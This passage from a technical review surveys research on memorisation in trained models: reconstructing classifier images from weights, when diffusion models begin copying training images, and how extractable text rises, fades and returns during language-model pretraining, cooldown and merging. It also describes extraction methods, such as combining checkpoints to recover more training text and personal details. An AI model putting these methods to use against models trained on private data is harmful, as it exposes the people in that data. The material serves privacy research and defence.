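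Something similar happens in larger networks. Their hidden units output zero when their input is negative, so each image activates a particular set of units. Among images that activate the same set, the gradient changes linearly with the image. The equation therefore still holds if two such images with the same label are merged into their weighted average, or if one image is split into two. Even with more equations than unknowns, the solution may not be unique, because some equations may be redundant.

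Refael and colleagues proved that, for networks with one hidden layer that satisfy the equation exactly, a false dataset can lie arbitrarily far from the real images if the real images leave some direction of the input space unused. For example, if a corner pixel is zero in every training image, that pixel does not affect the trained network's output, so a false dataset could give it a value of 1,000 in one image and −1,000 in another. A set of 500 images with 3,072 values each always leaves some direction unused, so Haim and colleagues' experiments met this condition. However, their networks had two hidden layers, which the proof does not cover.

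Prior knowledge rules out many of these alternatives. Anyone who knows that pixel values lie between −1 and 1 can reject an image with a value of 1,000. In the two-dimensional example, this range excludes (1, 100) but not (1, 0). Knowing the range therefore limits how wrong a reconstruction can be, but does not make it unique.

Refael and colleagues tested how much this knowledge matters in two experiments. In the first, they trained a network on 500 artificial points at distance 1 from the origin in 784-dimensional space. They then started the search at various distances, to represent attackers with better or worse knowledge of the data. The final mismatch was between 330 and 332 every time, but the recovered points lay farther from the real ones when the starting distance was wrong. An attacker could not have used the mismatch to tell good reconstructions from bad. However, an exact solution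 would have a mismatch of zero, so the searches ended at imperfect solutions rather than the exact alternatives that the theory describes.

The second experiment used Haim and colleagues' network for colour photographs. The researchers adjusted it to behave as if its developer had added a secret constant to every pixel before training, and they dropped the penalty for values outside the valid range. With a constant of 0.5, the search recovered only vague features of a few training images, and with a constant of 5 it failed completely. Many of the results looked like averages of several training images, as expected if the search had merged them. The researchers acknowledge that a secret constant is not a proven defence, because an attacker might be able to work out the range of the data from the network itself.

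### Does longer training protect a classifier's images?

Haim and colleagues reported that training for longer improved their reconstructions, which makes sense because the weights then satisfy the equation more closely. Refael and colleagues concluded the opposite, that more thoroughly trained networks are harder to attack. Their argument concerns how far a training image can be split into two false ones. For a network with one hidden layer, they proved that the two false images can each lie at least this far from the original, provided the network still assigns them to the same class:

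$$\min_j \frac{a_j}{\varepsilon + \gamma c_j}$$

Here $a_j$ is the size of the input that hidden unit $j$ receives from the image, and $c_j$ depends on the coefficients and on that unit's output weight. The number $\varepsilon$ is the remaining mismatch in the weight equation, and $\gamma$ is how far the training data extend in the direction of the split. Longer training reduces $\varepsilon$, which increases the guaranteed distance.

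The size of the effect depends on $\gamma$. Suppose $a_j$ is 1 and $\gamma c_j$ is 0.1 for every unit. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the guaranteed distance from 5 to about 9, and further training cannot raise it above 10. If the data do not extend in that direction, $\gamma$ is zero. The same reduction then raises the distance from 10 to 100, and further reductions can raise it without limit. This calculation holds the other quantities fixed, although training changes them too.

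The result shows that false datasets exist farther away, but not that an attacker's search will end at one. It also assumes the attacker has no prior knowledge, but one who knows the range of pixel values can reject the most distant false datasets. Refael and colleagues did not run an experiment that varied the length of training.

Haim and colleagues made one such comparison by training networks for 10,000 passes through the data instead of their usual million, which left the loss on the photographs about a thousand times higher. The reconstructions were "very similar" in quality, even though the network trained on digits did not yet classify every training image correctly. The comparison covered only two small datasets, but it suggests that developers can't rely on either longer or moderately shorter training to protect a classifier's training images.

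### How a perfectly trained image generator becomes a copier

Most research on training time and copying in image generators concerns diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to each training image, and the network learns to estimate the noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove it a little at a time.

At each noise level, the network is in effect learning the score, which is the direction in which a small change to a noisy image would most increase its probability:

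$$s(x) = \nabla_x \log p_\sigma(x)$$

Here $p_\sigma(x)$ is the probability density of images with noise of size $\sigma$ added. The developer wants the score for all the images that might have been in the dataset, such as all photographs of faces. The training loss, however, is computed only from the $n$ images that are in it. The function that minimises this loss is called the empirical score, and simple algebra gives

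$$s_{\text{emp}}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\, x_i - x\right), \qquad w_i(x) = \frac{e^{-\|x - x_i\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|x - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}}$$

This direction points from the noisy image towards a weighted average of the training images, in which the nearest ones count most. For example, the training set might contain just two one-pixel images, with brightness 0.2 and 0.8, and the noisy image might have brightness 0.6. With heavy noise ($\sigma = 1$), the two weights are almost equal and the average is 0.51. With light noise ($\sigma = 0.1$), the nearer image has a weight of 99.75% and the average is 0.7985. As the noise falls towards zero, the process ends at one of the two training images.

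A classifier can fit its training set perfectly and still classify new images well, but a diffusion model that fits its training data perfectly will produce only copies. Marion and Wu (2026) argue in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that theories developed for classifiers therefore do not apply to image generators. Diffusion models produce new images only because training stops before they reach a perfect fit, or because something prevents them from reaching it.

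### Two training times

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured when diffusion models begin to copy their training images. They trained models on between 128 and 32,768 photographs of celebrities' faces, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels in greyscale. The main model had 4 million parameters. At 40 points during training, they generated 10,000 images and counted an image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. They assessed image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike.

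The models began to produce good images after about 100,000 steps, regardless of training set size. Copying began later for larger sets, at around $300n$ steps for $n$ training images. Between these two times, the models produced good images without detectable copying.

| Training images | Good images from about | Copying from about | Steps in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 100,000 steps | 77,000 steps | None |
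| 1,024 | 100,000 steps | 307,000 steps | 207,000 |
| 16,384 | 100,000 steps | 4.9 million steps | 4.8 million |

Training on sixteen times as many images thus makes the safe period about 23 times as long. With fewer than about 330 training images, copying begins before the generated images are good. Checkpoints from the model trained on 1,024 faces fit this pattern, with no copies among the generated images after 190,000 steps and 47.2% copies after 1.62 million.

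Doubling the network's width, which roughly quadrupled its parameters, halved both the time to good images and the time to copying. The smallest dataset with a safe period between the two was therefore about the same for all three network sizes tested, from 1 million to 16 million parameters.

In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) found the same proportional delay in much larger models. They trained networks with about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 small colour photographs. Even the largest training set contained only about 50 million pixel values, or one for roughly every ten parameters. By the end of training, the proportion of generated images that were copies ranged from 1% for the largest set to 100% for smaller ones. When they stopped training on 16,384 images at the onset of copying, they found no copies among 32,768 generated images, and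 the FID was 5.4, its best value in the run.

Finding no copies in a sample of that size is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 11,000, at 95% confidence. It is also weak evidence of what someone with the weights could recover by other means. Favero and colleagues tested this more directly by training two models on non-overlapping sets of 2,048 faces and having both generate images from the same starting noise. Until copying began, the two models produced nearly identical images. Afterwards, each model's images became more like those in its own training set. The early images therefore depended very little on which faces a model was trained on.

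When Favero and colleagues trained a text diffusion model, which fills in masked characters, on between 64 and 1,024 passages from Wikipedia, the delay before it began copying was again proportional to the number of passages.

### Why more images delay copying

The empirical score has a smooth part, which is nearly the same for any large sample of faces, and a part specific to the training images. At low noise, the specific part is concentrated in a small region around each image. Each region accounts for only $1/n$ of the training data, so it has little influence on each update.

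Favero and colleagues worked this out for kernel regression, a simpler learning method that approximates some very wide neural networks. The error in each component of the score shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\lambda \tau}$, where $\tau$ is training time and $\lambda$ is a rate specific to that component. For the smooth part, the rates do not depend on $n$. For the part around each training image, the typical rate is proportional to $\sigma^\nu / n$, where $\nu$ depends on the method, so the time needed to learn it is at least proportional to

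$$\frac{n}{\sigma^\nu}$$

Doubling the number of images halves the rate and doubles the time. Bonnaire and colleagues found the same proportionality in a different simplified network, where only the last layer is trained. Neither analysis covers the full networks used in the experiments, but Favero and colleagues confirmed the predicted dependence on $n$ and $\sigma$ in small networks with one hidden layer, including some that don't meet the theory's conditions.

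The number of times a model sees each image does not alone determine when it starts copying. Bonnaire and colleagues' larger experiments could not show this, because each step used 512 images, so $300n$ steps amounted to about 154,000 views of every image whatever the value of $n$. They therefore also trained models on sets of 128 to 512 faces, with every image included in every step. If the number of views were decisive, copying would have begun at the same step for each set. It still began later in proportion to $n$, so a face in the largest set needed about four times as many views as one in the smallest. They found the same with up to 4,096 artificial data points and two different training algorithms.

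Marion and Wu's results do not fit this neatly. They trained models on small colour photographs and varied the batch size, the number of images in each step, from 16 to 128. The number of steps before copying began was inversely proportional to the batch size, so copying began after a fixed number of views. But Favero and colleagues found that batch size made almost no difference in their small networks. This may be because batch size matters only while batches are small, but none of these studies tested this in a single set-up.

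All three teams found that, with the batch size fixed, the number of training steps before copying begins is proportional to the number of training images. But the number of steps per image varies with the training setup. Bonnaire and colleagues found that Adam, a widely used training algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight, reached both stages in far fewer steps on artificial data. A developer would need to measure when copying begins for their own model and settings in order to stop before then.

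### Choosing when to stop, and what it costs

Small trial runs can help with that measurement. Favero and colleagues fitted the relationship using training sets of up to 2,048 images and predicted the onset for 16,384 images to within 12% of the measured value. This is encouraging for a developer who can't afford to train a large model until it starts copying, but the prediction extended only to a set eight times larger, with the same kind of model and data.

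Image quality is a less reliable guide to when copying begins. In Favero and colleagues' example, the FID was best at about the time copying began. Marion and Wu found that the FID could improve, worsen and then improve again. It was also almost the same whether they compared the generated images with the training set or with held-out images. A model that copies its training photographs can score well because the copies look like real photographs. A growing gap between the training loss and the held-out loss gave a better warning. Bonnaire and colleagues found that it opened some time before copies appeared.

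Favero and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, on 8,192 captioned images. After 8,192 steps (16 passes through the data), generated images resembled their nearest training images about as much as images in the dataset resembled one another. By 262,144 steps (512 passes), the similarity had doubled and some outputs were clear copies. The comparison used 200 generated images at each point and checked them only against the fine-tuning images, so it did not measure how much the model had memorised in its original training.

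Stopping training early can also leave a model with much still to learn. Favero and colleagues showed this with strings of symbols from an artificial grammar, which let them check every output against the rules. A model trained on 16,384 strings learned to write valid new ones well before it began copying, but one trained on 256 produced valid strings only by copying. In a harder grammar with five levels of rules, a model trained on 1,024 strings learned the lower levels but never the top two, and its strings followed the top two levels' rules only once it began to reproduce training examples. A developer with too little data may therefore have no checkpoint that is both free of copying and good enough to use.

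### When copying never appears

If the number of training images exceeds a threshold that depends on the network and the data, the network is too small to represent the empirical score closely enough to reproduce its training images, however long it trains. In Bonnaire and colleagues' simplified network, the threshold equals the number of hidden units. They did not measure it for their image models, but they showed that the number of images needed to avoid copying rose with training time, and they expect it eventually to level off at the threshold.

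A high learning rate can also prevent copying. In earlier work with two colleagues, Marion and Wu showed that gradient descent cannot settle at a solution where the loss curves too sharply for the size of its steps. The empirical score is usually such a solution, so large steps keep the model away from it. The limit on curvature is inversely proportional to the learning rate, which suggests that lowering the rate late in training may remove this protection. The network's structure may also help. Convolutional networks, for example, tend to combine local patterns in new ways.

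For large datasets, the usual reason for little copying may be that training ends before copying begins. If the figure of 300 steps per image applied to 100 million images, copying would begin after 30 billion steps. The true figure for a large modern model could be very different, but Marion and Wu think the delay is long enough to explain why most such models show little copying, and they regard the question as largely settled.

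Yet Bonnaire and colleagues point to earlier studies in which Stable Diffusion and DALL·E did reproduce some of their training images. Duplicates in the training data may partly explain this. In the kernel analysis, how fast an image is learned depends on its share of the training data, so an image that appears 100 times should be memorised about 100 times sooner than one that appears once. The experiments on training time did not test this prediction. If it holds, a stopping point chosen for the typical image would come too late for the most duplicated ones.

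## How extractable text changes during pretraining

During pretraining, a language model can lose the ability to reproduce a passage and sometimes regain it later. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that controlled when the model saw each passage. By the end of training, the model had not memorised text that appeared only in the first quarter of the run. Text that appeared only in the last quarter was easier to extract than text spread over the whole run. Studies that followed passages through existing training runs are harder to interpret, partly because a model can easily predict some passages it has never seen.

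### Following passages through one training run

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, tracked passages through the training of Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers published both the training data and regular checkpoints. Most of the analysis concerns the model with 1 billion parameters, which trained for about 143,000 steps of 2 million tokens each. The team counted a passage as memorised if the finished model, given the first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly by greedy decoding. They left out computer code and passages that repeat themselves, and drew 32 passages for each of four groups:

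| Group | Does the finished model complete it? | Copies in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated, memorised | Yes | More than five |
| Rare, memorised | Yes | Five or fewer |
| Repeated, control | No | More than five |
| Rare, control | No | Five or fewer |

The average loss on the memorised passages diverged from the loss on the controls by step 256 for repeated passages and by step 1,000 for rare ones, both within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised passages when given the true tokens before them, almost twice the share for the controls. Exact extraction came later, and around halfway through training the model could complete almost half of the memorised passages.

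Exact extraction lags because a single wrong token fails the test. If errors fell independently, a model that predicted 80% of tokens correctly would complete fewer than one 32-token passage in a thousand. It would need to predict about 98% correctly to complete half the passages.

Memorisation of these particular passages can't fully explain the early gap in loss, because the model had not yet seen most of them. It needed about 95,000 steps to go through its corpus once. A passage with five copies, spread evenly, had only about a 5% chance of appearing in the first 1,000 steps. A passage would have needed about 370 copies to appear once, on average, by step 256. The memorised passages were therefore probably easier to learn from other text, such as near-copies and standard phrases. Biderman and colleagues similarly note that passages a model seems to memorise after a single exposure often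 follow templates or other frequent patterns.

The model's score on a test of basic English grammar also levelled off around step 10,000, and some general circuits form early in training. Memorisation therefore begins before the model has finished learning general patterns.

### Why some passages need repetition

To explain the different loss curves, Eichin and colleagues split each change in a passage's loss into contributions. At every step, the training program subtracts an update from the weights. This update is the sum of contributions from each passage in the batch, from weight decay and from momentum, which carries over part of the earlier updates. One contribution $u$ changes the loss on a passage by

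$$\Delta \ell = -\|\Phi\| \, \|u\| \, \cos(\Phi, u)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the gradient of the passage's loss, averaged along the path from the old weights to the new ones. Its length $\|\Phi\|$ is the passage's sensitivity, or how strongly its loss depends on the weights, and $\|u\|$ is the size of the update. The cosine measures alignment, which is positive when the update lowers the passage's loss and negative when it raises it.

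Alignment separated the groups most clearly. The alignment between a passage and the update that its own appearance would cause averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for repeated memorised passages, about 0.25 for rare memorised ones and about 0.18 for the controls. For updates of the same size and passages of the same sensitivity, a single appearance therefore lowers the loss more on passages that end up memorised.

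From step 256 onwards, updates from other training data were negatively aligned with the repeated memorised passages, and increasingly so until the end of training. Weight decay also worked against these passages. For the rare memorised passages, the alignment with other data stayed close to zero for most of training.

A small negative alignment can matter because it acts at every step. Suppose a passage has a sensitivity of 2, and training on it once contributes an update of size 0.01 with an alignment of 0.35, which lowers its loss by 0.007. If the other data contribute an update of size 0.05 with an alignment of −0.001 at each later step, the loss rises by 0.0001 per step and the gain disappears after 70 steps. The passage therefore has to appear about every 70 steps to stay memorised. If the alignment were zero, the gain from one appearance would last indefinitely.

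Eichin and colleagues conclude that repeated passages depend on their copies to survive training, while some rare passages survive because other updates hardly affect them. But they chose the groups according to what the finished model could reproduce, so any rare passage that later training had overwritten would have ended up among the controls. The result therefore describes the rare passages that survived, and a developer cannot use it to predict which rare passages will survive.

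The updates in this analysis were also simulated. Pythia's checkpoints do not include the optimiser's internal state, which the training program uses to calculate momentum and scale each weight's update. At each checkpoint, the researchers added the passages they were studying to a batch of text from the end of the training data and computed one update. They left out momentum and estimated the scaling from other text. The results show what would probably have happened if a passage had appeared at that point in training, but leaving out momentum could have biased them.

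The list of memorised passages came from earlier work on Pythia, and the team could not reproduce exact extraction for 10% to 20% of the passages they drew from it. Only a small share of tokens differed, so they suspect small numerical differences in hardware and software. This is another sign that exact-match tests can be fragile.

#### Forecasting which passages a model will memorise

Eichin and colleagues also tested whether these measurements could predict the outcome early. They fitted a simple linear classifier to the 128 passages and tested it on held-out passages. At step 10,000, the classifier was right for 84.4% of passages using loss alone and 90.6% using loss, sensitivity, update size and alignment, a difference of about eight passages. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, it was right for 77.3% and 88.3%. Loss was less informative there because larger models also predict the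 control passages well.

This accuracy would be much less useful on a real corpus, because half of the test passages were memorised, whereas the true share may be a few per cent. If 22 passages in every 1,000 were memorised and the classifier was right 90.6% of the time on both memorised and unmemorised passages, it would flag about 20 memorised passages and 92 unmemorised ones. Computing the measurements for a whole corpus would also take too much computation. Biderman and colleagues still list predicting which sequences a model will memorise as an open problem.

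### Inserting text at chosen times

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) controlled when the models saw each passage. They trained a set of open models on web text with inserted book passages, invented biographies, chat logs and test questions. They removed matching documents from the rest of the corpus and assigned each item at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so the items left out are a fair comparison. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller, 100-billion-token corpus.

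The timing experiment used six models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Two models received the insertions only in the first or second half of training, and four received them only in one quarter. The reference points were a model that received the insertions throughout training and one that never received them.

The model with insertions in the first quarter of training had not memorised them by the end. The model with insertions in the last quarter had memorised more, and could reproduce more, than the model with insertions throughout. For items with 256 copies, the researchers used intermediate checkpoints to track the probability that the models gave to Wikipedia passages, and how often they gave a higher probability to an inserted sentence than to a paraphrase of it. Both measures rose while the copies were being inserted, peaked when the insertions ended,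 and then fell if training continued.

This is strong evidence that a model can forget even heavily repeated text once the copies stop. The comparison between the first and last quarters is especially informative because both models saw one of the 256 copies about every 47 steps. The comparison between the last-quarter model and the model that saw copies throughout training is harder to interpret, because the latter saw them about 188 steps apart, so the two models differed in both the spacing and the recency of the copies.

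The learning rate may also have contributed. It followed a cosine schedule, so it was still at about 90% of its peak when the first-quarter insertions ended, and many large updates followed that could overwrite them. In the last quarter, it fell from about a quarter of its peak to a tenth. Those smaller updates were still large enough for the model to memorise the text, and little training remained in which to forget it. Wei and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with a constant learning rate, so it is unclear how much of the forgetting depends on the schedule.

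The researchers recommend placing sensitive data early in training. Their experiment supports this for the finished model, but it covered only one model size, with one run per condition. They also point out that the tests give only a lower limit on how much the models had memorised.

### Diluting the same text in more data

In a second Hubble experiment, Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and trained models with 8 billion parameters on each. In nearly all of their tests, memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies when the corpus was larger. A password that appears a given number of times is therefore less likely to be memorised in a larger corpus.

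Dilution also increases the amount of training between copies. With 256 copies, the average gap grew from about 188 steps to about 930. Eichin and colleagues found that other updates steadily weaken Pythia's memorisation of repeated passages. If the same happens here, longer gaps should leave a passage less well memorised. Wei and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

Dilution did not protect the most repeated text. For passages from little-known books, the researchers tested how well a model's loss separated inserted passages from those left out. They report the chance that a random inserted passage has a lower loss than a random one left out, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the results for models trained on 500 billion tokens:

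| Copies inserted | 1-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.556 |
| 16 | 0.552 | 0.732 |
| 64 | 0.730 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

At 64 copies, the larger model reproduced the passages almost every time, despite the larger corpus. A developer who adds both data and parameters may therefore gain little protection. Dilution also depends on the extra data containing no further copies of the sensitive text, which is hard to guarantee for web data.

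### Passages that disappear and return

Two studies from 2024 found that passages can become extractable again after apparently being forgotten. In *Uncovering Latent Memories*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2024) studied checkpoints of two open models, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia between training steps 10,000 and 20,000 and the 7-billion-parameter Amber over a short stretch of training. They gave each checkpoint the first 32 tokens of a passage and counted the token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn its 64-token continuation into the real one. To avoid the effect of repetition, they excluded passages that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with other training text from the same period.

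The number of edits needed to match a passage exactly often changed between checkpoints, but the average and the spread across passages stayed about the same. The number fell as often as it rose. Some passages needed more than 50 edits at step 10,000 but fewer than 10 at a later checkpoint, although the researchers had found no further copies of them in the data.

Duan and colleagues call these passages latent memories. To test the idea, they took the model from step 10,000 and added a small amount of random noise to every weight, about as much as ordinary training would change it. They did this 200 times and kept the version whose output came closest to the real passage. This recovered the passages that would later reappear, but not passages that the model never reproduced during the period or had not yet seen. They concluded that the memory stays stable in the weights, while further training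 changes only whether the model can produce it.

A simpler explanation is that greedy decoding had always come close to reproducing these passages. If a wrong token is only slightly more likely than the right one, greedy decoding still picks it, and the rest of the continuation may then need dozens of edits to match the original. A tiny change in the weights could reverse the order of the two tokens and bring back the whole passage while barely changing its loss. Duan and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation, because the latent passages already had much lower loss than the other groups. They recommend using loss to detect such passages.

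The model also probably learned some of these passages from more than one copy. The three examples printed in the paper are a licence notice from a scientific article, an automatic message from a chat channel and a website disclaimer, all of which are likely to have similar versions elsewhere in the corpus. The search for copies covered only the period under study, so it would have missed any from the first 10,000 steps.

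Leybzon and Kervadec (2024), in *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, followed many more passages over a much longer period, testing 112 checkpoints of OLMo 7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI, on the opening 64 tokens of about 1.2 million documents. Given the first 32 tokens, the finished model reproduced the next 32 exactly for 26,423 passages, or 2.19%.

Half of these passages first became extractable within the first 6% of training, but most did not stay extractable. Many became extractable and then stopped being extractable 15 to 20 times. Three-quarters of the way through training, the model completed 4,722 passages that it had failed to complete at the previous checkpoint, and only 129 of them had never been extractable before. Of the 4,538 passages that it could no longer complete at the next checkpoint, all but 102 became extractable again later. Some failed completions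 differed from the original by a few words, and others had nothing in common with it.

### Early, middle or late?

Leybzon and Kervadec tentatively recommend placing sensitive data in the middle of training because, among the passages the finished model could reproduce, the number that were extractable grew fastest in the first fifth of training and jumped again at the last checkpoint. Wei and colleagues instead advise placing such data early. Differences between the studies explain much of the disagreement.

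| Study | Copies of each passage | When the model saw the passage | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Known, from 0 to 256 | Chosen by the researchers | Probability, choice between answers, exact completion |
| Leybzon and Kervadec | Not counted in the full corpus | Unknown for OLMo | Exact completion |
| Duan and colleagues | No other copy found in the period | Original order of the data | Edits after greedy decoding |
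| Eichin and colleagues | Five or fewer, or more than five | Original order, with simulated updates | Loss and exact completion |

The jump at the last checkpoint in Leybzon and Kervadec's data comes from how they selected the passages. When many passages are extractable at some checkpoints and not at others, choosing those that succeed at one checkpoint includes some that succeeded there by chance. When the researchers instead chose passages by their success at the three-quarter checkpoint, they found the same jump there, followed by an immediate drop. The jump at the last checkpoint is therefore not evidence that the end of training is special.

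The rapid early growth is also weak evidence about where to place data in training, because the researchers did not know when OLMo trained on each passage. After 5,000 of its 555,000 steps, the model could complete 3,096 of the test passages. If the passages were spread evenly over training, it had trained on only about 11,000 of them by then, and would have had to memorise more than a quarter after one exposure. Many of the 3,096 were probably formulaic openings that the model could complete without having trained on that document. That would also explain why almost half of them remained extractable at every checkpoint in the last 80% of training, since formulaic text stays easy to predict. Leybzon and Kervadec found similar patterns in Pythia, but they say their results do not prove that data order has any effect.

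In Hubble's timing runs, Wei and colleagues found that early insertions led to less memorisation than late ones. This is direct evidence against the idea that the middle of training is safest. If it were, the models with insertions in the second or third quarter should have memorised less than the model with insertions in the first. Biderman and colleagues report that other research also suggests that models memorise less of the data they see early. Pythia's developers had predicted that a model would be more likely to memorise data from later in training. Their first experiments found no effect of order, but two later studies with better methods confirmed the prediction.

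Biderman and colleagues also cite evidence that models are most "absorbent" between 10% and 20% of the way through training. They suggest that models lack the language skills to store exact wording very early in training and have less spare capacity later. This is consistent with the Hubble result, because a model may memorise text easily in the 10–20% window and still forget it over the rest of training.

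Results also depend on the measure used. In Hubble's 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wikipedia passages with four copies in the training data had measurably lower loss than passages left out of it, but exact completion showed no difference until 16 copies. Exact tests therefore miss weak memorisation and exaggerate small fluctuations in passages near the threshold for exact completion. Loss changes more smoothly, but comparing it across checkpoints requires unseen passages as controls.

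These results bear on the claim that forgotten text remains latent. Duan and colleagues found that latent passages have low loss, so if much of the text inserted in Hubble's first quarter had remained latent, it should have shown up in the probabilities that Wei and colleagues measured alongside exact completion. Those results are averages, however, so a few individual passages may have survived. Duan and colleagues also followed passages for a much shorter period, at most 10,000 steps or about 21 billion tokens, while Hubble's first-quarter text had 75 billion tokens of further training in which to fade. Nobody has yet added random noise to the Hubble models to see whether it brings back any of the early insertions.

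Eichin and colleagues found that, in the Pythia family, other training data and weight decay erode memorisation of repeated passages less in larger models. In the largest models, weight decay even helped slightly to preserve memorised text. Placing text early in training might therefore protect it less from extraction in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters than it did in Hubble's smallest model.

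Current evidence supports placing sensitive text early in training rather than in the middle, and the end looks like the worst place for it. The cooldown also happens at the end, so text that developers add then deserves particular care.

### What several checkpoints reveal together

If different checkpoints can reproduce different passages, someone with several of them can extract more than someone with only the last. More, Ganesh and Farnadi (2024), in *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks*, measured how much more. They drew 100,000 sequences from the first 100,000 steps of Pythia's training and tested them on checkpoints saved after that point, so every checkpoint had already seen every sequence. They gave the 6.9-billion-parameter model 50 tokens and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly. A passage with prompt $p$ and true continuation $x$ counted as extracted if any checkpoint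 succeeded:

$$\max_i \; \mathbb{1}[\text{Gen}_i(p) = x] = 1$$

Here $\text{Gen}_i(p)$ is the text that checkpoint $i$ produces from the prompt $p$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two texts match and 0 otherwise. For example, if two checkpoints can each reproduce 1,000 passages and 600 of these are the same, together they can reproduce 1,400 different passages.

The combined extraction rate across checkpoints was more than 1.5 times that of any single checkpoint. Results were similar for 11 checkpoints of OLMo 7B. Leybzon and Kervadec's figures are consistent with this. In their study, 44,559 passages could be completed by at least one of 112 checkpoints, about 1.7 times as many as the finished model could complete. However, some of those completions may have come before the model had seen the passage.

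Combining checkpoints also extracted more personal details. More and colleagues used a detection tool to find 2,000 such details in the training data, gave the models the text just before each one, and checked whether the detail appeared in the next 100 tokens they generated. The best single model produced 22.16% of the details. Combining models of different sizes raised this to 30.97%, and combining checkpoints from different training steps raised it to 33.07%.

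Removing duplicates from the training data lowered the extraction rate, but combining prompt lengths, model sizes and checkpoints still extracted more text than a single test. The combined tests extracted as much text from models trained on deduplicated data as the best single test did from models trained on data with duplicates.

Some of the increase may be due to luck. Every extra checkpoint is another chance to guess a predictable continuation, and a common name is easy to produce somewhere in 100 tokens. More and colleagues did not run the same combined test on comparable text from outside the training data, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from memorisation. An attacker would also need to recognise which of several answers was correct, which the researchers acknowledge could require a lot of resources.

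More and colleagues argue that companies create the same opportunity when they release a model in several sizes or update it regularly. Their experiments used checkpoints from uninterrupted pretraining runs, so they did not measure the gain for commercial products that have been fine-tuned differently.

Placing sensitive text early in pretraining protects it less if the developer publishes intermediate checkpoints. In the Hubble run with insertions in the first quarter, the model had memorised the text most strongly at about the moment the insertions ended. A developer who placed personal records early and released only the final weights might benefit from the later forgetting. If the developer also released the checkpoint from the end of the first quarter, anyone could run the extraction test on that checkpoint instead.

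## What cooldown, model merging and fine-tuning do to extractability

Cooldown, model merging and fine-tuning can each change which training text someone can extract, sometimes in ways that the model's loss does not reveal.

### Cooldown

*Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* (2026) examines checkpoints of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. It compares the likelihood the model assigned to training text with its ability to complete that text from the opening. Data from the final cooldown were significantly more extractable than earlier data, even though the model had trained on the cooldown data fewer times in total.

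This agrees with the Hubble experiment, in which Wei and colleagues found that late insertions were easier to extract than early ones. Hubble tests timing more cleanly, because in an ordinary training run the cooldown data also differ in kind from earlier data, and some of the cooldown text may be easier to predict. The OLMo 2 result shows the effect in a much larger model trained in the usual way.

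A falling learning rate has two opposing effects. It weakens the trace that a new passage leaves in the weights, but it also slows the erosion of traces already there. Suppose a passage leaves a trace proportional to the current learning rate, and each later step removes a share of the trace that is also proportional to the learning rate. If the rate falls in a straight line from its peak to zero, the trace that remains at the end is proportional to

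$$v\,e^{-a v^2/2}$$

Here $v$ is the learning rate when the model sees the passage, as a fraction of the peak, and $a$ measures how fast the model forgets. Training at the peak rate for the length of the cooldown would reduce a trace to $e^{-a}$ of its strength. If $a$ is 4, a passage seen at the start of the cooldown ends with a trace of 0.14, one seen halfway through with 0.30, and one seen 90% of the way through with 0.10. A passage seen one cooldown-length before the cooldown began would end with only 0.0025, so a single exposure halfway through the cooldown would leave a stronger trace than a hundred exposures at that earlier point.

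This simplified calculation uses an invented value of $a$, but it shows how a few late exposures could outweigh many early ones. It also suggests that the most exposed text may come from the middle of the cooldown rather than its last steps.

### Merging

Merging combines several models by averaging their weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \sum_i \alpha_i \theta_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

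Developers often merge models at the end of pretraining. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues ran mid-training twice with the data in different orders and averaged the two resulting models.

The OLMo 2 study found that prompting with the start of a passage often extracted more text from a merged model than from any of the models combined to make it (a "merging anomaly"), even though the merged models' losses suggested less overfitting.

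A model's loss on an example doesn't always determine whether the model can reproduce it exactly, because greedy decoding only requires the correct token to be the most likely one at every step, however small its lead.

Suppose two models have each almost memorised the same 50-token passage. Each gives 49 of the tokens a probability of 0.95, but gives the remaining token 0.4 and a wrong alternative 0.5, so greedy decoding fails with both. The token they get wrong is different for each model. If averaging their weights produces a model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.8, the average loss per token rises from 0.07 to 0.22, which looks like weaker memorisation, but greedy decoding now reproduces the whole passage.

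Sampling gives the opposite result in this example. Each original model would produce the passage in about 3% of samples, and the merged model would produce it in about 0.0014%. A merging anomaly measured with greedy decoding might therefore disappear or reverse under sampling.

In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) suggest that merged models may keep some memorised text because all the models being merged had trained on it. They fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2 on news articles, giving each copy its own set plus a shared set of 1,000. They scored memorisation by comparing how likely each article was under the model being tested and under the original GPT-2. A score of 1 means no change, and lower scores mean more memorisation. Each copy scored 0.22 on everything it had trained on. The merged model, made by averaging the three copies, scored 0.24 on the shared articles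 but about 0.66 on the others. It also predicted held-out articles better than any of the copies did.

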